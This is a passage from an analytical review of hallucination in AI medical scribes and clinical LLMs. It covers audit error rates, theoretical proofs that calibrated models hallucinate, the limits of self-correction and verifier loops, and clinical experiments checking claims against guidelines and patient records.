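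The results also depended on which model checked the notes. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone found errors in 54.8% of them, about twice the share for Claude Opus 5.

Clinicians checked some of the findings, but their checks do not settle which standard is right. A physician on the research team reviewed 21 of the upheld findings without knowing which items the models had upheld, and agreed with 20. An independent clinician reviewed 12 others and agreed with all of them. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only 33 of the 618 findings. The two clinicians also reviewed 13 possible errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all of them genuine.

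The strict standard may have excluded many real errors, in which case 31.3% is too low, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever a researcher shows them as a possible error. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the two clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items they saw. Clinicians also don't always agree with each other. In a study by Bergman and colleagues (2026), cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

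Other teams have found smaller shifts of the same kind. Fox and colleagues report that when researchers at one clinical documentation company accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported, the share of notes counted as having a hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. At another company, an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working without its help flagged errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the software may have flagged harmless wording.

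A published error rate therefore means little unless the researchers also say what they counted and how strictly. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches the Tortus team's rate per sentence, and their rate per note would have been many times higher.

### Why the audits disagree about omissions

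In earlier audits, omissions made up most of the errors. Fox and colleagues compare their result with those of three other studies. Biro and colleagues tested two commercial scribes, Anderson and colleagues (2025) tested five, and Kernberg and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4.

| Audit | Who or what judged the notes | Omissions as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | Human reviewers | 86.3% |
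| Biro and colleagues, one scribe | Human reviewers | 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Human reviewers | 76.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, other scribe | Human reviewers | 54% |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models under a strict instruction | 23.1% |

The strict instruction better explains the low count of omissions than the idea that newer scribes leave out less. A model can check a dose by comparing two numbers, but upholding an omission requires a judgement that the missing fact belonged in the note. The models upheld 24.6% of the possible fabrications and 6.1% of the possible omissions. If they had upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest group of errors.

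The models also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note. This explained 10 of the 40 rejections the team examined. An auditor who requires each fact to be in the right section might have counted these as omissions.

The instruction can't explain the whole difference. Products differ too, because Biro and colleagues used the same reviewers for both of their scribes and still found that omissions made up 83% of errors for one and 54% for the other. This share can also mislead on its own, because it rises when a scribe invents less, even if the scribe omits as much as before.

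Counting the notes with omissions avoids that problem. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of their notes. In a clinic pilot they cite, physicians who assessed their own AI-drafted notes reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. The figures are close, but the physicians may have missed some omissions.

### Errors in notes that clinicians write

Clinicians make mistakes in their own notes too, so an AI scribe's error rate alone doesn't show whether the software has made records worse. The census by Fox and colleagues included no clinician-written notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that a human-written note contains on average at least one error and four omissions. The AI-written notes in their study averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones.

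The model looks slightly better on those numbers, and the team says its refined prompts brought major errors below the rates reported for human note-takers. But the human figures come from other studies, and the results depend heavily on the standard used to judge errors, so the comparison can't show that the model writes more accurate notes than a doctor.

Studies that assess AI-written and physician-written notes together are more informative, though their results disagree. Fox and colleagues describe one by a scribe company (Palm and colleagues, 2025), in which reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI-written notes and 20% of the physicians' notes on the same visits. The reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about hallucinations, so the physicians' rate may reflect the question as much as the accuracy of their notes.

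In a larger comparison, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers write notes on five standardised consultations. Thirty raters, who did not know whether a human or an AI had written each note, scored the human notes higher on every aspect of quality. The raters used a version of a common quality scale, but the original scale has performed badly elsewhere. When two people used it to score the same 220 emergency notes, their scores had almost no correlation (0.07).

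Results for other clinical texts are also mixed. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study, physicians' handoff notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and the LLM's scored 4.52. *Clinical Text Summarization*, from 2023, found fewer hallucinations in summaries by LLMs adapted to the task than in those by human experts. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

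*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* tested summaries of simulated general-practice records. Clinicians rated the AI-written summary above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, in part because it left out less important information. They also found 11 inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries. One summary said the doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. In the record, the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that would have shown any worsening had not yet been done.

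A fair comparison would have the same reviewers judge doctor-written and AI-written notes under the same instruction, without knowing which was which. It would also use the notes as filed, because a doctor still has to review the AI scribe's draft, whereas her own note is usually finished when she stops writing.

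## Theory: why errors survive generation and checking

An LLM can produce false statements even if everything in its training data is true. Kalai and Vempala proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) for arbitrary facts, which are facts that no rule can predict, such as a stranger's birthday. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523 isn't arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

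### Why predicting text leads to false statements

The proof concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the probability it gives to statements matches how often they occur in real text. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. The argument then has four steps:

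1. Some arbitrary facts occur many times in the training data, some once and some never. The share that occur exactly once is an estimate of how often the next true statement would be a new one. In the same way, if a fifth of the birds in a birdwatcher's log belong to species she has seen only once, about a fifth of her next sightings should be new species.
2. A calibrated model must give about that much probability to statements that were not in its training data.
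3. Nothing in the data shows which of these new statements are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones. A person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones.
4. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to false statements.

This gives a lower limit:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof behind this estimate gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times, which presumably include the usual dose of a common drug.

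Kalai and Vempala simplified the problem by assuming that the model writes without a prompt, that each training document contains at most one fact, and that all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that under similar assumptions, a model that produces anything outside its training data will very probably produce some false statements, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone will not prevent this. A model that only repeated its training data would avoid this problem, but it could not write about a new patient.

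The limit is a poor predictor of a real product's error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship and found that its general shape held, but the numbers varied a lot between models and datasets.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They reasoned that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Any language model can be used to test validity by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this test is run on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, the rate at which the model generates errors must be at least about twice the test's error rate, apart from corrections for miscalibration and for the number of valid answers.

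This version also covers errors that don't involve rare facts. The model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, and the question contained all the information the model needed.

### What the proofs leave open for clinical text

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had further training. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, also from 2025, makes the stronger claim that hallucination is intrinsic to systems that face unlimited open-ended questions. It argues this partly from problems that no algorithm can solve in every case. The two positions are compatible because a clinical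 product can decline to answer.

Models often guess when they are unsure, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raised the expected score. They propose telling the model in advance the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average.

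The same incentive could affect scribes if developers reward complete notes without penalising invented details. It would encourage guesses like the aspirin allergy that one scribe recorded after an inaudible answer.

A scribe mostly doesn't need to recall facts, because the transcript supplies them. Kalai and Vempala wrote that there is "no clear statistical argument" for why a model must hallucinate when it has a source. If comparing the text with the source can identify the errors, a developer can filter them out. The proofs therefore set no minimum error rate for scribes. The errors in the audits must have other causes, such as gaps in the source or a model that handles the source badly, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the letters.

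The proofs apply more directly to a model that answers a clinician's question from memory, for example about a drug interaction that appeared once in its training data. Such a model can also make errors because its memory is limited, and *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) uses this limit to explain confident false statements even when the number of facts is finite.

### Checking with and without new information

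In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model would not give the right answer first if it can recognise its mistake. They were discussing intrinsic self-correction, their term for a model reviewing its answer with no outside feedback. A request to check the answer adds no facts about the question, and it may even push the model away from a good answer.

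In their experiments, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored 75.9% on school mathematics problems at first and 74.7% after two rounds of self-correction. It scored 84.3% when the researchers used the answer key to stop it from changing right answers. The key supplied information that the model lacked and that a clinic would not have.

A model that has learned a wrong fact about a drug will probably use that fact again when it checks its answer. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) shows formally that models trained repeatedly on their own output cannot systematically gain information about the truth without an independent signal. Checking a single draft involves no training, so the result applies only by analogy.

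Rechecking can still help with slips. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models leave errors in their own output that they have the knowledge to catch, and that they respond more readily to errors presented as coming from elsewhere. A scribe must also reread the transcript, which may reveal that the note lists "losartan 100 mg" where the doctor said 50 mg. Rereading cannot recover an inaudible answer, and a model that missed the doctor's change from a thumb splint to a wrist brace may miss it again.

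Retrieval adds new information, such as the guideline passages that Masimov and colleagues gave their verifier. But the search may return the wrong passage, and an answer that repeats a false passage is still false. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out this limit formally. In tests on medical questions, Kim and colleagues also found that retrieval can help less when a model has difficulty reconciling the retrieved text with what it learned in training.

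A deterministic tool is an ordinary program that always gives the same result for the same input. One that compares the doses in the transcript with those in the note would not misread the text in the ways the model does. However, it would check only doses. It could flag 100 mg in one and 50 mg in the other, but it could not detect that the doctor had withdrawn the thumb splint.

Models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using a different LLM as the verifier. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

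Adding more models runs into the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

With 100 judges and the same correlation, the result would still be below five. A clinician who was in the room brings information that none of these models has.

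### The arithmetic of stacked checks

Suppose a batch of drafts contains E false claims and T true ones. A self-correction loop repairs a share c of the false claims. It also wrongly refutes a share f of the true claims, and rewriting turns a share d of those into errors. A clinician then catches a share h of the remaining errors.

After the loop, E(1 − c) of the original errors remain, and the loop has added Tfd new ones. The clinician misses a share 1 − h of both, so the residual error is

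[E(1 − c) + Tfd] × (1 − h).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false. The loop repairs 35 of them (c = 70%) and leaves 15. It also wrongly refutes 19 of the true claims (f = 2%) and introduces errors into four of those (d ≈ 21%). That leaves 15 + 4 = 19 errors for the clinician. These numbers are invented for illustration, and the next section gives measured ones.

| Errors left among 1,000 claims | No reviewer | Reviewer catches 20% | Reviewer catches 40% |
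|---|---|---|---|
| Without the loop | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| With the loop | 19 | about 15 | about 11 |

In this example, the loop is worth having even if it makes the reviewer less effective. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors without the loop misses 30, while one who catches only 20% of those left after the loop misses about 15. But a hospital that assumed the catch rate would stay at 40% would underestimate the remaining errors, expecting 11 instead of 15.

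A stricter verifier may refute more true claims, so it is not always better. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) replaced a cheap verifier with a stronger one on hard mathematics problems. The share of wrong answers accepted fell from 42% to about 5%. But the stronger verifier rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it rejected roughly 15% of the right ones. Suppose a clinical verifier had those rates, and rewriting fixed every false claim it rejected but spoiled the same share of the rejected true claims as before. More than 30 errors would then remain instead of 19.

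Running the loop again may not help much either. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for repeated rounds. They assumed that the model fixes a constant share of wrong answers and spoils a constant share of right ones in each round. With the rates in the example, the 19 errors would fall to about ten after a second round and seven after a third. They would level off at about six, where each round spoils as many claims as it repairs. The loop could eventually remove every error only if it never spoiled a true claim.

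The formula closely matched five rounds of self-correction in tests of eight models, but those models answered each question afresh. In a loop that checks single claims, the verifier has already accepted many of the 15 remaining false claims. If it accepts them again, a second round will leave them unchanged. For open-ended questions, *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the gains came in the first round or two, after which accuracy often levelled off or fell.

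The records from a loop of generation and checking cannot show how many errors remain. Rajput and colleagues ran a system in which a large model checked a smaller model's answers and the smaller model trained on the corrections. By the large model's checks, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. Each experiment was a single training run, but variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

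The residual-error formula does not count omissions from the draft or new errors that the reviewer introduces. A loop that checks only the claims already in the draft does not detect omissions, so they all reach the reviewer.

### Why the catch rate changes after a loop

A self-correction loop changes which errors doctors see, so a hospital that measured how many errors its doctors catch in raw drafts can't assume that the catch rate will stay the same once the loop is added.

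Suppose that 30 of the 50 false claims are obvious and 20 are subtle, and a doctor catches 60% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Without the loop, she catches 18 + 2 = 20 errors, or 40%. The loop repairs 27 of the obvious errors and eight of the subtle ones, but the four correct claims it makes false are also subtle errors. She therefore receives three obvious errors and 16 subtle ones, and catches an average of 3.4 of the 19. Her catch rate falls to 18%, although she reads as carefully as before.

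Experiments with LLMs give some support for this. Rajput and colleagues had one verifier check answers from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large, apparently because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. The tasks were school mathematics problems and the verifier was another LLM, so the result may not apply to doctors reading notes.

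The catch rate could also rise. For example, the doctor may immediately notice a misspoken dose that the verifier accepted. The result depends on whether the clinician and the verifier overlook the same errors, and only a test on drafts that have been through the loop can show that.

### Rare errors and long shifts

The loop also makes errors rarer, which may make them harder to find. Psychologists have studied how attention declines over time and how people tend to miss rare targets.

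In Norman Mackworth's classic 1948 study of attention over time, *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, participants watched a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and reported when it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

People are more likely to miss targets that are rare, even when they don't have to keep watch for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more inclined to answer "nothing there".

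The effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

Not every study has found a prevalence effect. In *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant change in accuracy when they varied the share of chest images with an abnormality between 2% and 28%. They measured how well readers could tell normal from abnormal images, and that ability can stay the same even if readers become more reluctant to report a finding.

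Most of this research used images or simple signals. *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested a task closer to reading notes, in which participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common. But each email is a separate item that is either an attack or harmless. A clinician has to find one wrong word in a page of true statements, often by comparing the note with a source, and she can read at her own pace.

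Errors in AI-written notes may also be too common for the effect to be strong. If each note has 25 claims and errors fall at random, the loop in the example reduces the share of notes with an error from 72% to 38%. Even 38% is far above the 1% in the laboratory studies. The effect could matter more for rarer, specific errors, such as a missing drug allergy.

Experiments may also overstate the share of errors that doctors catch. An experimenter who plants an error in every draft makes errors more common than they would be in a clinic using good software. If doctors are more likely to miss errors in notes when errors are rare, as they are with cancers in mammograms, they will catch a larger share in such an experiment than they would at work.

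## Experiments on self-correction loops

A verifier can find only the errors it has enough information to detect. In the simplest self-correction loops, the model has only the question and its own first answer. Other loops add guideline passages or the patient's record.

### Loops without outside evidence

The models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 are now several generations old, but self-correction without outside feedback also brought little benefit in a more recent test on medical questions.

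In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models that were already old. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MedQA (drawn from American licensing exams), HeadQA (from Spanish specialist exams) and PubMedQA (from the abstracts of research papers). Each model reasoned step by step and chose an answer. A second prompt instructed it to review that reasoning critically and either approve the answer or replace it. The review could repeat up to ten times, and the model received no search results or answer key.

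| Questions | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273) | 87.8% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| HeadQA (244) | 91.4% | 90.6% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (500) | 70.8% | 69.0% | 71.6% | 69.6% |

The changes are small, and some may be due to chance. GPT-4o gained about 13 correct answers on MedQA and lost nine on PubMedQA. Zhan and colleagues report only these net changes. GPT-4o must have changed at least nine right answers on PubMedQA to wrong ones, but it could also have changed 30 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 21 others.

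The reviews changed little because GPT-4o approved more than 85% of its first answers in each collection. On PubMedQA, 29% of those answers were wrong. Even if every answer it objected to was wrong, it still approved nearly half of its wrong answers at the first check. Extra rounds did not steadily raise accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini's score on MedQA rose and fell from round to round.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a test of problems in materials science, reports that self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better across five models that answer without a long reasoning phase. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised the answer for a fault it did not have. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, apparently because the models had initially got more of the easy ones right. Clinical drafts resemble the easy questions in that most of their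 claims are true.

Exam questions may also understate how much a loop changes a model's output. Rahmani and colleagues gave six models the same non-medical questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models rarely changed their multiple-choice answers but changed their open-ended ones more often, and in later rounds they increasingly replaced right open-ended answers with wrong ones. Clinical notes are open-ended text, so a loop has more room to correct errors in them or introduce new ones.

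### A loop that checks claims against guidelines

Masimov and colleagues gave their verifier passages from four European cardiology guidelines as outside evidence. They tested the loop on 160 questions, of which 100 described a patient using details from published case reports and 60 asked for facts such as a treatment threshold. An internist, one of the three authors, reviewed every question.

The system works in five stages:

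1. GPT-5.4 writes an answer of six or seven sentences from memory. The prompt tells it not to hedge, because vague wording could hide an error from the verifier.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker and cheaper model, splits the answer into single claims and labels each one as a statement about the guideline or about the patient.
3. A search finds the five guideline passages closest in meaning to each guideline claim.
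4. GPT-4.1-mini compares the claim with those passages and marks it as supported, refuted or unverifiable, with a one-sentence reason.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims. The system then splits and checks the new answer, and it can repeat the correction up to three times.

The system marks every claim about the patient as unverifiable and does not check it, because a guideline contains no facts about an individual. If an answer gave the patient the wrong age or an extra diagnosis, the system would not catch the error.

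The team tested four set-ups for searching the guidelines. The first kept each table of recommendations whole, and the second split the tables into single recommendations or rows. The third also limited the search to the right guideline, and the fourth to the right section. Each set-up answered all 160 questions in three separate runs, which gave 1,920 final answers. Within a run, all four set-ups checked the same first draft for each question, so the 1,920 answers come from at most 480 drafts.

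### Fewer than half of the flags were hallucinations

At the first check, the verifier refuted claims 606 times. Different set-ups and runs often produced the same claim, so these refutations concern only 160 distinct claims (the number of questions is also 160, by coincidence). The researchers compared every refuted claim with the guidelines.

| What the audit found | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
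| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 59 |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
| The claim is correct according to another source, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 | 18 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |

Forty-seven percent of the flags pointed to a true hallucination, with the share ranging from 44.7% to 50.6% across set-ups. A developer who counted every flag as a hallucination would report about twice as many hallucinations as the verifier found.

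Most of the 59 hallucinations were nearly correct. Twenty-five gave a wrong number, such as a threshold or dose, and 14 made a recommendation stronger or weaker than it is in the guideline. Six cited a part of the guideline for something it does not contain.

The low precision is partly due to the cheap verifier. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge the same 606 claims using the same passages. It also refuted 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but it refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had found correct. If the loop had rewritten only the claims that both models refuted, 61% of its rewrites, instead of 47%, would have addressed true hallucinations, but it would have left 50 hallucinations unchanged.

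For the 113 disputed claims, both models may have misread the guideline in the same way, as models often do, or the audit may have been wrong. The internist confirmed the claims labelled as true hallucinations, except for three distinct claims that she moved to another category. She did not check the claims labelled as verifier errors in the same way, so the verifier may be somewhat more precise than the audit suggests.

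A single run of the loop caught 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed hallucinations, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. In each set-up, only five or six of the 59 were caught by all three runs. Masimov and colleagues recommend running the loop three times, which would add only a few cents per question.

This advice may overstate the benefit of repetition. Each run seems to have started with a new draft, so a hallucination that appeared in only one run may have been absent from the other two drafts rather than missed by the verifier. To measure the benefit, the team would have to check the same draft three times.

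These percentages also leave out any hallucination that no set-up flagged in any run, because the researchers audited only flagged claims. The 59 are the errors that the verifier found at least once, so the true share that a single run catches could be lower.

### How a wrong refutation becomes a wrong rewrite

Suppose a draft correctly gives 50 mm as the threshold for surgery in one group of patients, but the search returns a passage about a different group, for whom the threshold is 55 mm. (Both numbers are invented.) The verifier is allowed to use only the passages it receives, so it rejects the claim on the grounds that the guideline threshold is 55 mm.

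GPT-5.4 then receives the refuted claim and the verifier's one-sentence reason, with an instruction to fix that problem and keep everything else. It changes 50 to 55. At the next check, the search returns the same passage, which now appears to support the claim. The verifier accepts the claim and the loop converges, although the correction introduced an error into a draft that was right.

The model can also resolve the objection by weakening the claim. The verifier will accept "Surgery depends on the diameter" because it contradicts neither passage, but the answer no longer gives the doctor the number she asked for. If the model keeps 50 mm instead, the verifier may refute it again until the loop reaches its limit.

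All of these outcomes occurred in the experiment. The table shows what happened to the hallucinations and to the correct claims that the verifier wrongly refuted.

| Outcome | 59 hallucinations | 75 correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted at the limit | 6 | 8 |
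| Different outcomes in different set-ups or runs | 2 | 5 |

The loop repaired 38 hallucinations but turned 15 correct claims into errors. Those 15 were 20% of the wrongly refuted claims, close to the share assumed in the worked example for the residual-error formula. GPT-5.4 would not have flagged an error in 45.5% of the 44 instances the researchers classed as harm from correction, so a better verifier could have prevented some of this harm.

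Depending on the set-up, 85% to 95% of the loops converged, and 96% to 99% of all final answers contained no claim that the verifier still refuted. These rates don't show how often GPT-5.4 fixed an error, because an answer could also reach that state if GPT-5.4 had made the claim too vague to refute or if the verifier had accepted something false.

At the end, the verifier still refuted 76 claims in the remaining answers. The researchers judged 49 of these to be genuine errors and the other 27 to be correct. Of the 49 errors, 26 were original hallucinations that the loop had failed to fix, 17 were errors that correction had introduced, three came from a different guideline version, and three were new. These are again counts of flags, so the 17 may represent only a handful of distinct mistakes.

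### Testing the 1.7% error rate

The 49 genuine errors were in 32 of the 1,920 final answers. Masimov and colleagues report this share, 1.7%, and conclude that the loop reduced hallucinated content about tenfold.

Part of that reduction comes from a change of units, because the comparison is between 284 hallucinated claims at the start and 32 answers at the end. The number of hallucinated claims fell from 284 to 49, roughly a factor of six.

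The larger problem is that the 1.7% covers only errors that the verifier was still refuting when the loop stopped, so it excludes every false claim that the verifier accepted. To estimate how common those were, the researchers had the internist judge 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdicts on them.

She found five errors among the 100 sampled claims. Eleven of the claims had been included because GPT-5.4 disagreed with the verifier about them, and three of the five errors were among these. Such claims made up a much smaller share of all accepted claims. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so about 452 of them may have been wrong.

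That is an average of 7.4 accepted claims per answer. If errors fall at random, the share of answers with at least one accepted error is

1 − (1 − 0.032)^7.4 ≈ 0.21,

or about 21%. The confidence interval gives a range from 5% to 40%. Errors that cluster in a few answers would lower the figure, and corrections could have changed some of the claims later. However, the 606 flags can have sent at most 606 of the 1,920 answers back for rewriting, so more than two-thirds of the first drafts went through unchanged.

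Including the accepted errors also makes the loop look less effective. There would have been about 284 + 452 = 736 false claims at the start and 49 + 452 = 501 at the end, a reduction of about a third. Across the confidence interval, the reduction would range from about 19% to 62%. The loop still removes more errors than it adds, but most of the errors in this estimate were accepted and so never entered the loop.

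The estimate depends on five errors found by one clinician, and a second clinician might have judged some of them differently. It also covers only claims that the verifier marked as supported. Nobody checked the unverifiable claims, which include every statement about the patient in the 100 patient questions.

All five errors were small deviations from the guideline, not inventions. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. A third excluded 130 from a blood-pressure target that includes it. A fourth presented a treatment as recommended when the guideline says only that doctors should consider it, and the fifth made the criteria for safe exercise too broad. Masimov and colleagues suggest a program that compares the numbers and strength of recommendation in each claim with those in the retrieved passages. They estimate that it would have caught four of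 the five errors, though it would still need the search to return the right passage.

The loop's gains likely came from the guideline passages. GPT-5.4 wrote from memory, and the passages supplied facts that it lacked or had out of date. But the team did not run the loop without passages, so the experiment can't show how many errors rechecking alone would have fixed. The search also matters, since the set-up limited to the right section caught 47 of the 59 hallucinations across its three runs, compared with 42 for the two unfiltered set-ups. However, that system was told which section each question came from, and a clinician asking her own question may not know the right section.

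### Loops that reread the patient's record

When a model summarises a record, the facts it needs are already in its input. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rereading that record removes hallucinations. The models turned doctors' accounts of hospital stays into discharge instructions for patients. Clinicians then counted the hallucinations without knowing which model had written each text.

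The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. In one version, the model reread the record and revised its summary without hints about where the errors were. In two others, a detector first marked suspicious words. One detector was MedCAT, a program that matches clinical terms to standard medical vocabularies. The other was a prompt that asked a model to mark errors using detailed guidelines written for human annotators.

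| How the summary was made | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revised without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revised with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revised with the prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Written by the fine-tuned model | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Rereading without a detector removed most of the contradictions but added unsupported statements, so the total did not fall. The number of unsupported medicines rose from one to six. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the model to add important information missing from the draft. But the versions with detectors received the same instruction and ended with fewer unsupported statements.

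With the better detector, the total fell from 29 to 22, or 24%. Counts this small can differ by seven through chance alone, and Seethakantha and colleagues chose the better of two detectors' results as their headline. A reduction is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The team then paired each first draft with the loop's revision and fine-tuned the model to prefer the revision. The fine-tuned model produced 15 hallucinations, 48% fewer than before, without having to run the loop for each summary. Unsupported statements, which take a reviewer longest to check, fell from 21 to seven, while contradictions stayed at eight.

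The gain from fine-tuning varied between models. Hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 in a smaller Llama model and from 15 to 13 in Google's Gemma-3-4B. A single clinician counted the errors for those two models. Training on discharge instructions written by clinicians made Llama-3.1-8B worse, with 57 hallucinations. Clinicians draw on more than the account of the hospital stay when they write, so the model may have learned to add details that are not in the account.

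MedCAT added outside medical vocabulary and the prompt added definitions of errors, but neither detector gave the model new facts about the patient. The improvement over unguided revision therefore came from directing the model to reread particular words.

### Rejecting revisions that make an answer worse

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison step meant to stop a self-correction loop from spoiling good answers. Models answered 962 questions about patients' discharge summaries. After writing an answer, each model reread the summary to look for the answer's most serious error. If it found one, the system retrieved an example from another patient's record to guide a new answer. The model then compared the two versions and kept the original if the revision seemed to contain more errors.

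GPT-4o judged whether the answers matched the reference answers. It accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones, so the researchers also published corrected scores based on 100 answers that medical students had checked.

| Model | Judged correct, before → after | Corrected score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% → 50.8% | 48.1% → 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% → 81.9% | 76.9% → 85.9% |
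| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% → 90.1% | 92.1% → 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% → 92.6% | 91.6% → 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% → 93.4% | 96.3% → 98.0% |

All five models improved on the corrected scores, by 1.2 to 9.0 percentage points, and the gains for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen2.5 were statistically significant. But BioMistral's uncorrected scores fell by three points. Liao and colleagues explain that this model often could not follow the instruction to criticise its answer, and that long records left little room in its input for anything else.

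The corrected and uncorrected scores are inconsistent. The researchers' correction formula reproduces the corrected scores from before the loop, but it turns BioMistral's 50.8% after the loop into about 44%, not the reported 50.4%. The corrected table gives each model's best result, so the corrected and uncorrected scores may come from different versions of the pipeline. The correction itself is also uncertain because only 13 of the 100 checked answers were wrong, and GPT-4o had accepted two of them. DeepSeek's gain is large with or without the correction, but the smaller gains are less certain.

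Most of the improvement probably came from rereading the discharge summary. The retrieved examples were about other patients, so they could not supply missing facts, and adding them without the self-critique rarely raised accuracy and often lowered it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had no such record to reread when they reviewed their exam answers, which may explain why their accuracy hardly changed.

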